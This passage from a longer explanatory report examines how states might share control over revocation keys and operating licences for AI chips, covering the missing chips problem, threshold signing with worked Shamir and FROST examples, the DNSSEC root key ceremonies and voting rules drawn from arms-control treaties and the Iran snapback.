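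Requiring both states to agree to a revocation is no better than host control in either case. It could be worse, because the foreign state could block a revocation that an honest host wanted. The foreign state might do so if its own spies were using the stolen key.

If the host and the foreign state both had to agree to keep a credential in force, a cheating host could not block revocation, but the foreign state could revoke the credential alone, which is the power the host wanted to escape. With credentials alone, this power adds little to the foreign state's existing freedom to reject reports, except that its decision would bind the other members. If every licence also needed both states' signatures, the foreign state could stop the chips by refusing to sign. With only two parties, no rule can protect the host from a false accusation and also prevent it from blocking a true one, so some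 proposals add more signers.

### The missing chips problem

A government could move some chips to a secret data centre and tell the other members that it had lost them, perhaps in a fire or to smugglers. Aarne and Petrie call this the missing chips problem. The other members would find the lie hard to prove, because owners do sometimes lose chips.

Suppose a state with 200,000 chips reports that 1,000 are missing. Revoking their credentials wouldn't prove its good faith, because a cheating state could do the same and still use the chips in a secret data centre, where they wouldn't need to send anyone reports.

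Refusing to renew the missing chips' operating licences would do more, because the chips would stop working. Aarne and Petrie suggest this as a way to rebuild confidence after a genuine loss, provided that others can verify the refusal. If only the host holds the licence key, others can't verify it, and even an honest host can't prove it. The host could announce that it had stopped issuing licences for those chips, then secretly sign some and carry them to the data centre on a memory stick.

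The refusal would convince a rival only if the missing chips also needed a signature from that rival, or from a body the rival trusts. This requirement must be in place before the chips go missing, because a state that has really lost its chips can't reach them to change their settings, and a state that is hiding them wouldn't make the change. Since nobody knows in advance which chips will disappear, all 200,000 would need the foreign signature. The foreign signer could then stop them all, so the host would have to give up its protection against a foreign shutdown to make its good faith believable.

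Aarne and Petrie suggest elsewhere that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so that it would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect hosts against abuse by one rival, but it wouldn't restrain the major states, which are the most able to run a large secret project, because each could secretly sign licences for its own missing chips. The rule could restrain a smaller host without a key, unless a friendly major state helped it.

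Longer licences would make a foreign signature less dangerous to the host, but missing chips could run for longer. This table assumes that renewal dates are evenly spread:

| Length of each licence | Most computing that 1,000 missing chips could still do | Share of the host's chips stopped after one week if the foreign signer refused them all |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7,000 chip-days | 100% |
| 90 days | 90,000 chip-days | 8% |
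| 1 year | 365,000 chip-days | 2% |

With 90-day licences, a host facing a complete refusal would still have half its chips running after 45 days, which gives it time to negotiate. The 1,000 missing chips could do as much computing as its whole fleet does in 11 hours. That might be an acceptable compromise for small losses, but 20,000 missing chips could do nine days' worth of the fleet's computing.

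Members could also make false claims of loss less believable. Aarne and Petrie point out that a cheating state's claims are believable only if other chips really do go missing at a noticeable rate. They propose sending failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, inspecting registered chips at random, and having each chip log when it was switched off, so that its owner has to explain any gaps. If honest owners lost only one chip in 10,000 each year, a state with 200,000 chips would expect to lose about 20. A report of 1,000 missing chips would be suspicious, with or without licences.

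### States that import chips and states that design them

A state that hosts chips but designs none has the most to gain from host control, because it now depends on a foreign company to vouch for all its chips. But it would still need to buy new ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their regulation of advanced AI. Sellers could enforce such a ban because there are few of them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

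An embargo works slowly, however. A state that replaces a fifth of its chips each year would take about five years to lose them all, but it would lose them within a week if someone refused to renew seven-day licences. Under host control, an importing state would still depend on its suppliers, but it would have years to negotiate or find others.

A small state might struggle to get its root accepted. It may not have the staff to guard a root key well, and a larger state could use that as a reason, or an excuse, to reject its reports. Some distrust would be justified, because a major power could hide a project in a friendly state's data centre and have that state vouch for the chips, much as some countries register foreign-owned ships with little scrutiny. Aarne and Petrie suggest that small states could vote as one bloc on changes to the chips' rules. Such a bloc could also share a root, which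 would spread the cost of guarding the key and make the root harder for a major power to reject.

The United States would lose the most from host control, since it can currently put pressure on foreign data centres through Nvidia. It would gain little at home, where it is already both the host state and the vendor's home state. China would gain protection for the Nvidia chips it has imported and give up no control over Huawei's.

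Host control would not help inspectors with Huawei chips in China, because even the enrolment check would depend on Huawei, so inspectors would have to start at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that each major bloc keep someone on site during production, and that a party other than the manufacturer test the security processors. American chips in American data centres would need the same safeguards for Chinese inspectors to trust the chips' reports.

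A state with its own chip industry could also leave the system by making chips without the security hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for others to react, and point out that no state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. They suggest that members could deliberately keep it that way. An importing state can't leave by this route, so it has more reason to care who controls the credentials of the chips it already owns. The United States would presumably want inspection rights in return for giving up control of exported chips, but those rights would be of little use if inspectors couldn't find tampered or missing chips.

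## How would several states share one revocation key?

Several states can share a revocation key by each holding a piece of it, so that a set number of them must cooperate to sign anything. Cryptographers call this threshold signing. If five states hold pieces and any three can sign, no state can revoke a rival's credentials alone, but any three can block a revocation by refusing to sign. The mathematics is well understood, but it only ensures that enough states have signed, not that the target has cheated. It also gives little protection if the holders act as a bloc. If chips instead need signed operating licences to keep running, any three states can stop a chip by refusing to sign.

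### Splitting a secret

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number, such as a signing key, into shares. Suppose the secret is 7, and states A, B and C should each get a share, with any two able to recover the secret. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at the secret:

- f(x) = 7 + 3x

A gets the height of the line at x = 1, B the height at x = 2, and C the height at x = 3. Their shares are 10, 13 and 16. The secret is the height at x = 0, which nobody receives.

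Two points determine a line, so any two states can recover the secret. A and B compute 2 × 10 − 13 = 7, while B and C compute 3 × 13 − 2 × 16 = 7. A single state cannot recover the secret because many different lines pass through its one point.

Real schemes do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime number. If the prime is 17, the shares in the example stay the same, and for each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one slope produces A's share. A therefore learns nothing about the secret from its share alone.

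For a higher threshold, a curve replaces the line. If any t of n holders should be able to recover the secret, the curve is a polynomial with t − 1 random coefficients:

- f(x) = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

Any t points fix this curve, and t − 1 points reveal nothing.

### Making a key that nobody has seen

Whoever draws the line knows the secret, so rival states would not want any one of them to draw it. In distributed key generation, each state draws a line of its own and privately sends the others one point each. Every state then adds up the points it has, including the one from its own line:

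| Line | A's point (x = 1) | B's point (x = 2) | C's point (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by A: 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Drawn by B: 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Drawn by C: 1 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total, which becomes the share | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The three lines add up to 7 + 3x, so the totals are shares of 7, a number that no state chose or saw. Each state also publishes values that let the others check its points and compute the joint public key.

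### Signing without reassembling the key

If A and B combined their shares to sign one revocation, each would know the whole key afterwards and could sign the next one alone. FROST, a widely used method of threshold signing, avoids this. It produces Schnorr signatures, which a single signer would make by picking a one-time random number k and computing

- z = k + c × secret

The challenge c is a number that anyone can calculate from the message, the public key and a published value derived from k. Because k stays hidden, z doesn't reveal the secret. The formula only adds numbers and multiplies them by public ones, so A and B can each compute part of it:

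1. A picks the one-time number 4 and B picks 5. Each publishes a value derived from its number.
2. Both calculate the challenge for the revocation they are signing. Suppose it is 2.
3. A computes 4 + 2 × (2 × 10) = 44. B computes 5 − 2 × 13 = −21.
4. Anyone adds the two results: 44 − 21 = 23.

Someone who held the whole key and picked 9 as the one-time number would get the same answer, since 9 + 2 × 7 = 23. The result is an ordinary signature that passes a check against one public key, and neither signer has revealed its share. In the full version, each signer uses two one-time numbers and ties them to the message, which stops an attacker from combining pieces of several signing sessions into a forgery.

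### Refreshing the shares

A thief might steal A's share in March and B's in June. The states can keep him from recovering the secret by refreshing their shares in between. Together they generate a random line that starts at zero, say 5x, and each state adds its value on that line to its share. The shares become 15, 23 and 31. The secret is still 2 × 15 − 23 = 7, but combining A's old share with B's new one gives 2 × 10 − 23 = −3, which is not the secret.

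A similar procedure can move the shares to a different group of states. The public key doesn't change, so the procedure would suit Petrie's off-switch, whose public key is permanent. The treaty's members could then admit a new holder without replacing any chips.

This works only if everyone deletes the old shares. If A and B secretly keep theirs, 10 and 13, they can still sign after others have taken their places.

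### Should the signature show who signed?

States could also share control without this mathematics. Each could keep its own ordinary key, and relying parties could accept a revocation if it carried valid signatures from at least three of the five states. Or the states could lock one whole key in a device that opens only when enough of them are present.

| Arrangement | What each state holds | What a relying party checks | Does the signature show who approved? | Where the whole key exists |
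|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold signing | A share of one key | One signature | No | Nowhere |
| Separate signatures | Its own key | Several signatures, which it counts | Yes | There is no joint key |
| Quorum that unlocks a device | A means of unlocking | One signature | No | Inside the device |

The Internet Governance Project (2007) proposed an arrangement like the second for the internet's root key. Several equal operators would each sign the same data, and anyone relying on that data could use any number of the available operators' keys. The system would therefore keep working if one operator failed.

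Separate signatures seem best for revoking credentials because they show which states took part. If a state helped to revoke a rival's credentials on a false claim of theft, the other members could identify it and hold it to account. A threshold signature does not show which states signed. The key-share holders could publish their votes alongside it, but the signature would be valid without those votes unless relying parties required both.

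Threshold signing makes more sense when a simple circuit checks the signature. A chip with one built-in public key can check a joint signature however many states hold shares of the signing key. Threshold signing is less useful for a programmable security processor. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) require the FlexHEG processor to accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorised it. Such a processor could check this by counting separate signatures.

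The locked device is the weakest choice for rival states. The state that hosts it could seize it, and its manufacturer might know how to bypass the lock.

### Standards in 2026

The Internet Research Task Force published RFC 9591, a specification of FROST, in June 2024. It is an informational document, not an official internet standard. It sets out the signing steps in detail but leaves distributed key generation to other work. States that distrusted each other would therefore have to agree separately on how to generate the key, which is the step that matters most to them.

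Off-switch designers would also have to choose the right kind of signature. Petrie's main design checks ECDSA signatures, which are harder to split among several holders because their formula involves dividing by the one-time number. Companies that look after cryptocurrency use threshold versions of ECDSA, but these are more complicated than FROST. Petrie also suggests adding some blocks that work without public keys, using secrets that the chip shares with the authoriser. These would be awkward for a group of states, because any state that knew a chip's secrets could license it alone.

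A large quantum computer could forge both Schnorr and ECDSA signatures. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, approved quantum-resistant signature schemes, the main one being ML-DSA. Those standards describe only a single signer. An ML-DSA key is difficult to share because the signer has to discard many attempts that would leak information about the key, and several holders would have to do this without revealing them to each other. Researchers have published versions for small groups. NIST issued drafts of a call for threshold schemes in 2023 and 2025, which is an early step towards a standard.

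States that wanted quantum resistance now could use separate ML-DSA signatures. Each signature is 3,309 bytes at NIST's middle security level, so three would add about 10 kilobytes to a revocation, which an inspector's computer could easily handle.

### How many states should have to sign?

If any t of n holders can revoke, then any n − t + 1 can block a revocation, because their refusal leaves only t − 1 willing to sign. Raising t by one means an abuser needs one more accomplice, but it also reduces by one the number of refusals needed to block a revocation.

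Suppose each holder independently backs an abusive revocation with probability a, and withholds its signature after a genuine theft with probability w. Then:

- chance that abuse succeeds = sum, from k = t to n, of C(n, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ
- chance of blockage = sum, from k = n − t + 1 to n, of C(n, k) × wᵏ × (1 − w)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders out of n. The table uses five holders, with a = 0.1 and w = 0.2. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has data on how states would vote.

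| Signatures needed (t) | Refusals that block | Abuse succeeds | Genuine revocation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 67% |

Suppose also that attempts at abuse and genuine thefts are equally common. Going from two signatures to three cuts the risk of abuse by 7.3 percentage points and raises the risk of a blocked revocation by 5.1 points. That is worthwhile unless a blocked revocation does over 1.4 times as much harm as an abusive one. Going from three to four cuts the risk of abuse by only another 0.8 points and raises the risk of blockage by over 20 points, so it is worthwhile only if an abusive revocation does at least 25 times as much harm as a blocked one. Abuse is probably not that harmful when only credentials are at stake, because the victim's chips keep running.

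These figures understate the chance of blockage if the accused state holds a share. It will never sign, so at t = 3 the revocation needs three of the other four holders, and the chance of blockage rises from 5.8% to 18%. If one of those four is an ally that also never signs, the remaining three must all sign, and the chance of blockage rises to 49%. Holding a share also helps protect a state from abusive revocation, lowering the chance that it succeeds at t = 3 from 0.86% to 0.37%.

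### When holders act as a bloc

The calculation assumes that each holder decides independently. Suppose instead that three of the five always act together, as close military allies might. The bloc backs abuse with probability 0.1 and withholds with probability 0.2, as a single state would, and the other two still decide independently.

| Signatures needed (t) | Abuse: all independent | Abuse: bloc of three | Blockage: all independent | Blockage: bloc of three |
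|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 10.9% | 0.67% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 10% | 5.8% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 1.9% | 26% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 67% | 49% |

When three signatures are required (t = 3), the bloc can sign without the other two holders, and they can neither sign nor block without it. The results are the same as if one state held the key. Requiring a fourth signature gives the two outsiders a joint veto, but abuse is still about 40 times as likely as with five independent holders.

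States can vote the same way without being allies. If three governments rely on the same intelligence service for evidence of a theft, one false report could persuade all three, though each might believe it had decided for itself. Their independence therefore depends on their sources of information as well as their politics.

Threshold signing can limit a bloc to one vote. In a bloc of three states, for example, the members can split the bloc's share again among themselves, so that at least two of them must cooperate to use it. The signing scheme doesn't determine which states belong to which bloc, though, and alliances may change while the chips are still in use.

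### Licences reverse the count

With operating licences, a chip keeps running only if enough holders keep signing. If renewing a licence takes r of n signatures, n − r + 1 holders can disable the chip by refusing to sign. Requiring more signatures under this scheme therefore makes abuse easier, because fewer holders need to refuse.

The next table uses the same five independent holders. Each refuses to license an innocent victim's chips with probability 0.1 and keeps licensing a cheat's chips with probability 0.2.

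| Signatures needed to renew (r) | Refusals that disable | Abusive shutdown succeeds | Cheat's chips keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.001% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.67% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.03% |

These are the revocation figures in reverse order. A treaty that required four of five signatures for a revocation would be very cautious. If it used the same rule for licences, any two states could stop a rival's chips by refusing to sign, and abuse would be nearly 180 times as likely to succeed as with revocation. Network failures also count as refusals.

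A chip's hardware design can impose a rule of this kind even if no treaty includes it. For two blocs that don't trust each other, Aarne and Petrie consider sending everything through two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each processor would protect against a backdoor in the other. But either processor could also stop the chip by producing a wrong output, so the chip would in effect need both blocs' approval to run.

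Licensing also creates far more work than revocation. A group of states could publish its revocations in one signed list a day. In Petrie's off-switch, every security block needs a licence for its own random number. For one calculation, he assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences a day for each block. That comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Under joint control, each licence would need r states to take part. Officials could not approve these one by one, so computers would sign automatically under standing instructions. A state would refuse by changing its computer's settings.

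### A licence from any one major state

Aarne and Petrie propose accepting a licence from any one of several major states, which sets r at 1. With five keyholders, each could keep its own chips licensed even if the other four refused, and any other state would need a licence from only one of the five.

This rule needs no threshold signing. Each state can have its own key, and the chip can store all five public keys and accept a licence whose signature matches any of them. The signature would then show which state had issued the licence.

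The drawback is that one state can protect a country that cheats. Suppose inspectors prove that a country without a key has tampered with 2,000 chips. Four major states refuse to renew the licences, but the fifth, which wants the country as an ally, keeps signing. The chips keep running, and the other four have to pressure the fifth through sanctions or diplomacy.

The rule also gives a thief five targets instead of one, and any one key would let him license as many chips as he likes. If each state independently had a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 4.9%. If renewal instead required three shares of a joint key, the chance that a thief would get enough shares would be about 0.001%.

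A one-signature licence is therefore useful mainly against people no major state wants to protect, such as smugglers or private groups running stolen chips.

If two signatures were required instead, four refusals could disable the chips. A keyholding state that broke the agreement would then need only one other keyholder's signature to keep its chips running. The same would be true of a keyholding state threatened with unfair revocation, because a rule based on the number of signatures doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

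### The internet's root key

The best-known key under shared control belongs to the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into internet addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that make forged answers detectable, and its chain of keys leads to a single root key. ICANN has operated that key since 2010 through a service called IANA.

Control of the root key was a political question because other countries objected to the US government holding a master key to the internet. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government option from 2008, would have given two or more organisations a share of the key each. Some or all of them would have combined their shares to rebuild the whole key each time, which threshold signing avoids. Verisign, the American company that maintains the root's data, suggested sharing the key among the twelve organisations that run the root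 servers. Five would have been needed to sign, so blocking a signature would have required eight to refuse.

ICANN chose a quorum that unlocks a device. The device signs at ceremonies attended by ICANN and Verisign staff, outside auditors, volunteers called trusted community representatives and sometimes guests (CircleID, 2023). A typical ceremony lasts three to four hours, and IANA invites more than the minimum number of volunteers in case someone's flight is late, according to its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. Foley (2026), IANA's cryptographic key manager, scheduled the 62nd ceremony for 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, with the next day as a backup.

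IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to be present to switch the device on. Each of the two sites has its own seven officers. The 14 officers come from 13 countries, and only one is American, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. None is Chinese or Russian, although a Russian served until 2023. Anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or PTI (the ICANN affiliate that runs the key) is ineligible.

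According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), each officer has a metal key to a safe-deposit box at the site, and a staff member must use a second key to open it. The box contains a smart card. Three of these cards, inserted one after another, activate the tamper-resistant device that contains the whole root key, and the officers hold no part of that key themselves. The cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the security doesn't depend on keeping the PIN secret.

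IANA does use secret splitting for its backups. Seven other volunteers, one of them Chinese, hold shares of the key that decrypts the backup copies, and five of the seven must bring their shares to recover that key. The backups stay at the two sites, so the seven couldn't use the root key even if they all conspired.

This arrangement makes secret misuse very difficult, because many people would have to take part or ignore it. It would give much less protection against the government of the country where the device is kept. Both sites are in the United States, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* reminds volunteers to have a US visa if they need one. The US government could keep foreign officers out or seize the equipment.

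IANA's rules also provide for emergencies in which too few volunteer officers are available. In April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, several officers sent their box keys to IANA staff, who held the ceremony while the officers watched by video. That was sensible, but it showed that the officers' control depends partly on the staff following the procedure.

The officers can be away for months because each ceremony prepares signatures for the next calendar quarter. IANA's policy limits each signature to 21 days of validity but lets IANA create it as early as 180 days before it expires. Licences for Petrie's off-switch could not be signed in advance like this, because the chip has to produce a fresh random number before anyone can sign.

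In an emergency, IANA expects to hold a ceremony 48 to 72 hours after announcing it. If states took as long to meet and sign a revocation, and relying parties checked for a new list daily, a thief could use a stolen key for up to four days after the theft was discovered. That delay would be tolerable for most thefts. However, IANA's volunteers approve routine work that nobody opposes, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly rival governments would sign a revocation that accused one of them.

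### The key change of October 2026

IANA replaced the DNS root key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. The relying parties are resolvers, the servers that look up names and check the signatures, and each must trust the new key before the old one stops signing. Most resolvers learn the new key automatically. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that a resolver accepts a new root key only if the old key has signed it and the resolver has seen it for at least 30 days. This prevents someone who briefly takes over the system from adding their own key.

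ICANN planned the first key change for 2017 but postponed it by a year because some resolvers did not seem ready. According to CircleID, the delay gave the organisers time to contact software developers who had neglected to add the new key, and the change in October 2018 caused only a few disruptions.

The second took even longer to prepare, as the dates in IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* show:

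- **April 2023:** IANA generates a replacement key, which it later abandons.
- **26 April 2024:** It generates another.
- **11 January 2025:** It publishes the new key, so that resolvers can begin to learn it.
- **11 October 2026:** The new key starts signing and the old one stops.
- **11 January 2027:** IANA plans to revoke the old key.
- **22 March 2027:** It plans to remove the old key from the root's data.

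On 15 October ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned. It was still assessing reports of problems in some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. The next change may be to the type of signature. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) recommends moving from RSA to ECDSA, which would still not resist a large quantum computer.

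IANA now plans to publish each new key about two years before the key is due to start signing, partly so that it can switch early if necessary. States that shared a revocation key could do the same by generating a second joint key at the start, with separate shares, and putting both public keys in their inspectors' software. If thieves collected enough shares of the first key, the states could switch to the second within days. Chip designers who build public keys into the circuit would have to include the spare before production, along with some way to make the chip stop accepting the first.

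## Which decision rule guards against both abuse and veto?

No single voting rule guards well against both abuse and veto, because each extra signature required to prevent abuse also makes a veto easier. An agreement can do better by letting a small number of states suspend a credential for a short time but requiring a larger number to revoke it permanently. It must also specify what happens if the members can't agree, which can matter more than the number of votes required.

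Threshold signing can't enforce a standard of evidence, a deadline or a ban on an accused state voting on its own case. If each state signs separately, the inspectors' software can enforce some of these rules, for example by ignoring the accused state's signature. A simple circuit with one built-in public key can't do this because it can't identify the accused state.

### Unanimity or a supermajority?

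In an appendix on FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie compare voting rules for changing the rules in a chip's firmware, a closely related decision. FlexHEG firmware expires, so refusing to sign the next version can stop a chip just as refusing a licence can.

The basic version of the proposal has a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, whose public keys go into each security processor during assembly. Every approver must sign every update. This makes it hard to use the rules against an approver, because that approver would have to sign too. The drawback is that each approver has a veto, so the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can get. Each extra approver also slows down agreement while AI keeps changing.

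The main alternative is weighted voting. An update would need k of n votes, some states would have more votes than others, and even a large multinational company might bargain for one. Aarne and Petrie worry that the majority would join together against one participant. For example, it could slow down a type of chip or AI model that one state mainly uses, to punish that state or make it share its technology.

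A state is safe from an abusive update only if it can block the update alone. If an update needs k of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. If an update needs seven of ten votes, a state with three can't block it, because the others still have seven. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for a blocking share, which would bring back the veto. States might accept majority rule if none could guess who would be outvoted, but the United States and China could probably guess.

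### What if the firmware expires during a dispute?

In the basic version, each update lasts about three months. The first versions might last only one month so designers could fix bugs quickly. The lifetime also limits how long an owner can keep using old rules after the approvers agree on new ones.

Aarne and Petrie considered dropping expiry and instead having owners attest to the rules they were using. An owner could then install the new rules, attest to them, and secretly switch back to the old ones. If the chips blocked that, a state could still delay installing the new rules until everyone else had done so. It would then be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid.

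Expiry prevents this, but it also means that every chip locks if the approvers can't agree on the next update, so any one of them can demand concessions for its signature. The worst case is an approver that has secretly found a way around the security on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could disable everyone else's chips and keep its own running.

For this reason, the basic version lets a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current firmware. Requiring only one signature would be simpler but easier to abuse. Suppose all the approvers agree in March to lower the limit on training runs. One of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old firmware and use it in some of its own data centres, where the chips cannot detect that a new update exists.

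Aarne and Petrie suggest several remedies and find a weakness in each:

- The rule could require more signatures for an extension. If there are only three approvers and two must sign, any two can hold the third to ransom by refusing.
- Chips could attest to the firmware they are running. This runs into the missing chips problem, because a state could keep the old firmware on chips that it had falsely reported lost.
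- Each approver's signing key could sit inside a FlexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver couldn't sign two conflicting versions. Nobody has yet worked out the details.

A baseline ruleset would make all these disputes less dangerous, because chips with expired firmware could still do ordinary work. The approvers might then not need an extension rule, and a state that lost a vote could fall back on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely, and they think a baseline would be too hard to build into early versions.

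Another option is to limit what future rules may contain, but no one knows how to express "do not disadvantage particular states" precisely enough for a chip to enforce it. A ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, would be easier to build because owners could decline any update that restricted them. But it would also stop the approvers from adding restrictions when they discovered a new danger.

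### Is a veto over AI development desirable?

One argument for keeping the veto is that advanced AI could affect everyone and might even threaten human survival, so perhaps nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major powers. Aarne and Petrie think this could work best if chips for AI research were separate from chips that run finished models. A dispute would then freeze research while hospitals and banks carried on under the baseline.

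Whether this appeals to a government depends on its view of a freeze. A government that sees further AI development as the main danger might welcome it, but one that fears falling behind or losing the medical benefits would see the same veto as blackmail. A freeze would also favour any state that had learned to get around the controls.

Even a government that wants the freeze has no reason to want a veto over revocation. A veto would keep a stolen key in use, and that key might be used to hide a training run that the freeze was meant to prevent.

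### Which side has to gather the votes?

Arms-control treaties have answered this question in opposite ways. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them don't vote against it.

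The convention deals with abuse after the inspection. The council reviews the inspectors' report and asks whether the accuser misused its right. If so, it considers making the accuser pay some of the costs.

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) requires the accuser to win the approval of at least 30 of the 51 council members within 96 hours of requesting an inspection. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote, so if both have seats, 20 of the other 49 members can prevent the inspection by not voting. If a third of each council favoured an inspection, a third opposed it and a third didn't vote, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons treaty but not under the nuclear test ban.

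Under the nuclear treaty, a request must also be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information that a state has gathered lawfully, or both. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself.

Once an inspection has begun, the burden of winning a vote shifts to those who want to stop it. The inspectors report within 25 days of the approval, and they continue unless 26 members, a majority of the whole council, vote within 72 hours to stop them. If the council later finds that the accuser abused its right to request inspections, it can suspend that right for a time or bar the accuser from the council, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation set up to run the treaty.

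For AI chips, the chemical rule would suit a short suspension of credentials, where speed matters and the chips keep running. The nuclear rule would suit a refusal to renew operating licences, which does far more harm if the accusation is false. Neither rule has had a real test, since no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical convention and the nuclear treaty has not entered into force. Even so, the texts show that many rival states were willing to give up voting in their own cases.

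### The Iran snapback

A third rule has been used, though the states that opposed its use still deny that it took effect. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on the country. Under the Council's normal voting rule, restoring the sanctions would have required nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked it.

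The Council avoided this by making the return of sanctions the default. If any participant in the deal complained of "significant non-performance" by Iran, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not block their return with a veto, while any other permanent member could veto that resolution.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback process against Iran in August 2025. The Security Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

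Russia and China say that this never happened. At a meeting in March 2026, Russia argued that the Western states had lost the right to use the snapback by breaking the deal, and noted that the United States had left it in 2018. The United Kingdom maintains that it followed the procedure fully, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* reports that Iran's envoy also denies that the Europeans had the right to act, and argues that all the restrictions ended when the underlying resolution expired on 18 October 2025.

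The dispute has weakened the sanctions in practice. In March the United States complained that Russia and China were blocking the sanctions committee, which still had no chair. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries vetoed a US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring the sanctions. Eleven members voted for it, according to Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*.

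| Rule | If the members do nothing | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, before an inspection | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 object within 12 hours |
| *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, before an inspection | There is no inspection | 30 of 51 approve within 96 hours |
| The same treaty, after the inspectors' first report | The inspection continues | 26 of 51 vote to stop it within 72 hours |
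| Iran snapback | Sanctions return after 30 days | A Security Council resolution, with nine votes and no veto |

The snapback avoided the veto once, but every later step that needed a new decision exposed the sanctions to the veto again. A compute agreement that relied on a default would therefore need to set up in advance everything the default depends on, including the status server, its staff and its budget. It should also specify whether a state that is breaking the agreement may accuse another.

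An automatic default would be much more powerful with licences than with credentials, because a refused licence stops the chip even if the target's allies reject the result.

### Galileo's urgent procedure

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has an encrypted signal for police forces, armies and other government-approved users. Under a 2021 EU decision, the member governments must agree unanimously on instructions for handling a security threat involving the system, which could mean denying someone access to the signal. If the response can't wait, the EU's foreign policy chief can issue provisional instructions alone. The governments must then confirm, change or cancel them as soon as possible.

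This arrangement lets someone act within hours without giving that person the final decision. But the 27 governments are partners who jointly choose the official, whereas the United States and China would be unlikely to give one person such power over their chips. "As soon as possible" is also a weak limit. If cancelling the provisional instructions also takes unanimity, one government can keep them in force indefinitely. A suspension that lapses on a fixed date avoids this problem.

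### Should the owner have to consent?

Heilman and colleagues, who studied abuse in the internet's routing certificates, proposed requiring an authority to get signed consent before withdrawing a certificate. The consent must come from the certificate's holder and from everyone further down the chain who would lose addresses. The authority publishes it as a small file when it withdraws the certificate. The holder is supposed to sign only after seeing that a valid replacement exists, or knowing that there won't be one.

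This doesn't give the holder a veto. If someone has lost a key or refuses to consent, the authority can revoke the certificate alone, but without a consent file to mark the change as routine, every relying party's software raises an alarm and people investigate.

The design also makes the record hard to falsify. Each authority already publishes a signed list of everything it has issued that is still valid. Heilman and colleagues would have each new list include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that the authority couldn't change its past lists unnoticed. Two relying parties could compare fingerprints to find out whether the authority had shown them different lists.

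Under the proposal, checking software would no longer treat a list's contents as invalid just because the list had expired. The need for this became clear on 20 December 2013, when an error at the Latin American registry let its lists expire. The researchers' software then rejected everything beneath them, including 4,217 pairings of an address block with a network, although nobody had revoked any. The proposed rule would have had the software mark them "stale" and raise an alarm. Inspectors could treat chips the same way if a status server failed.

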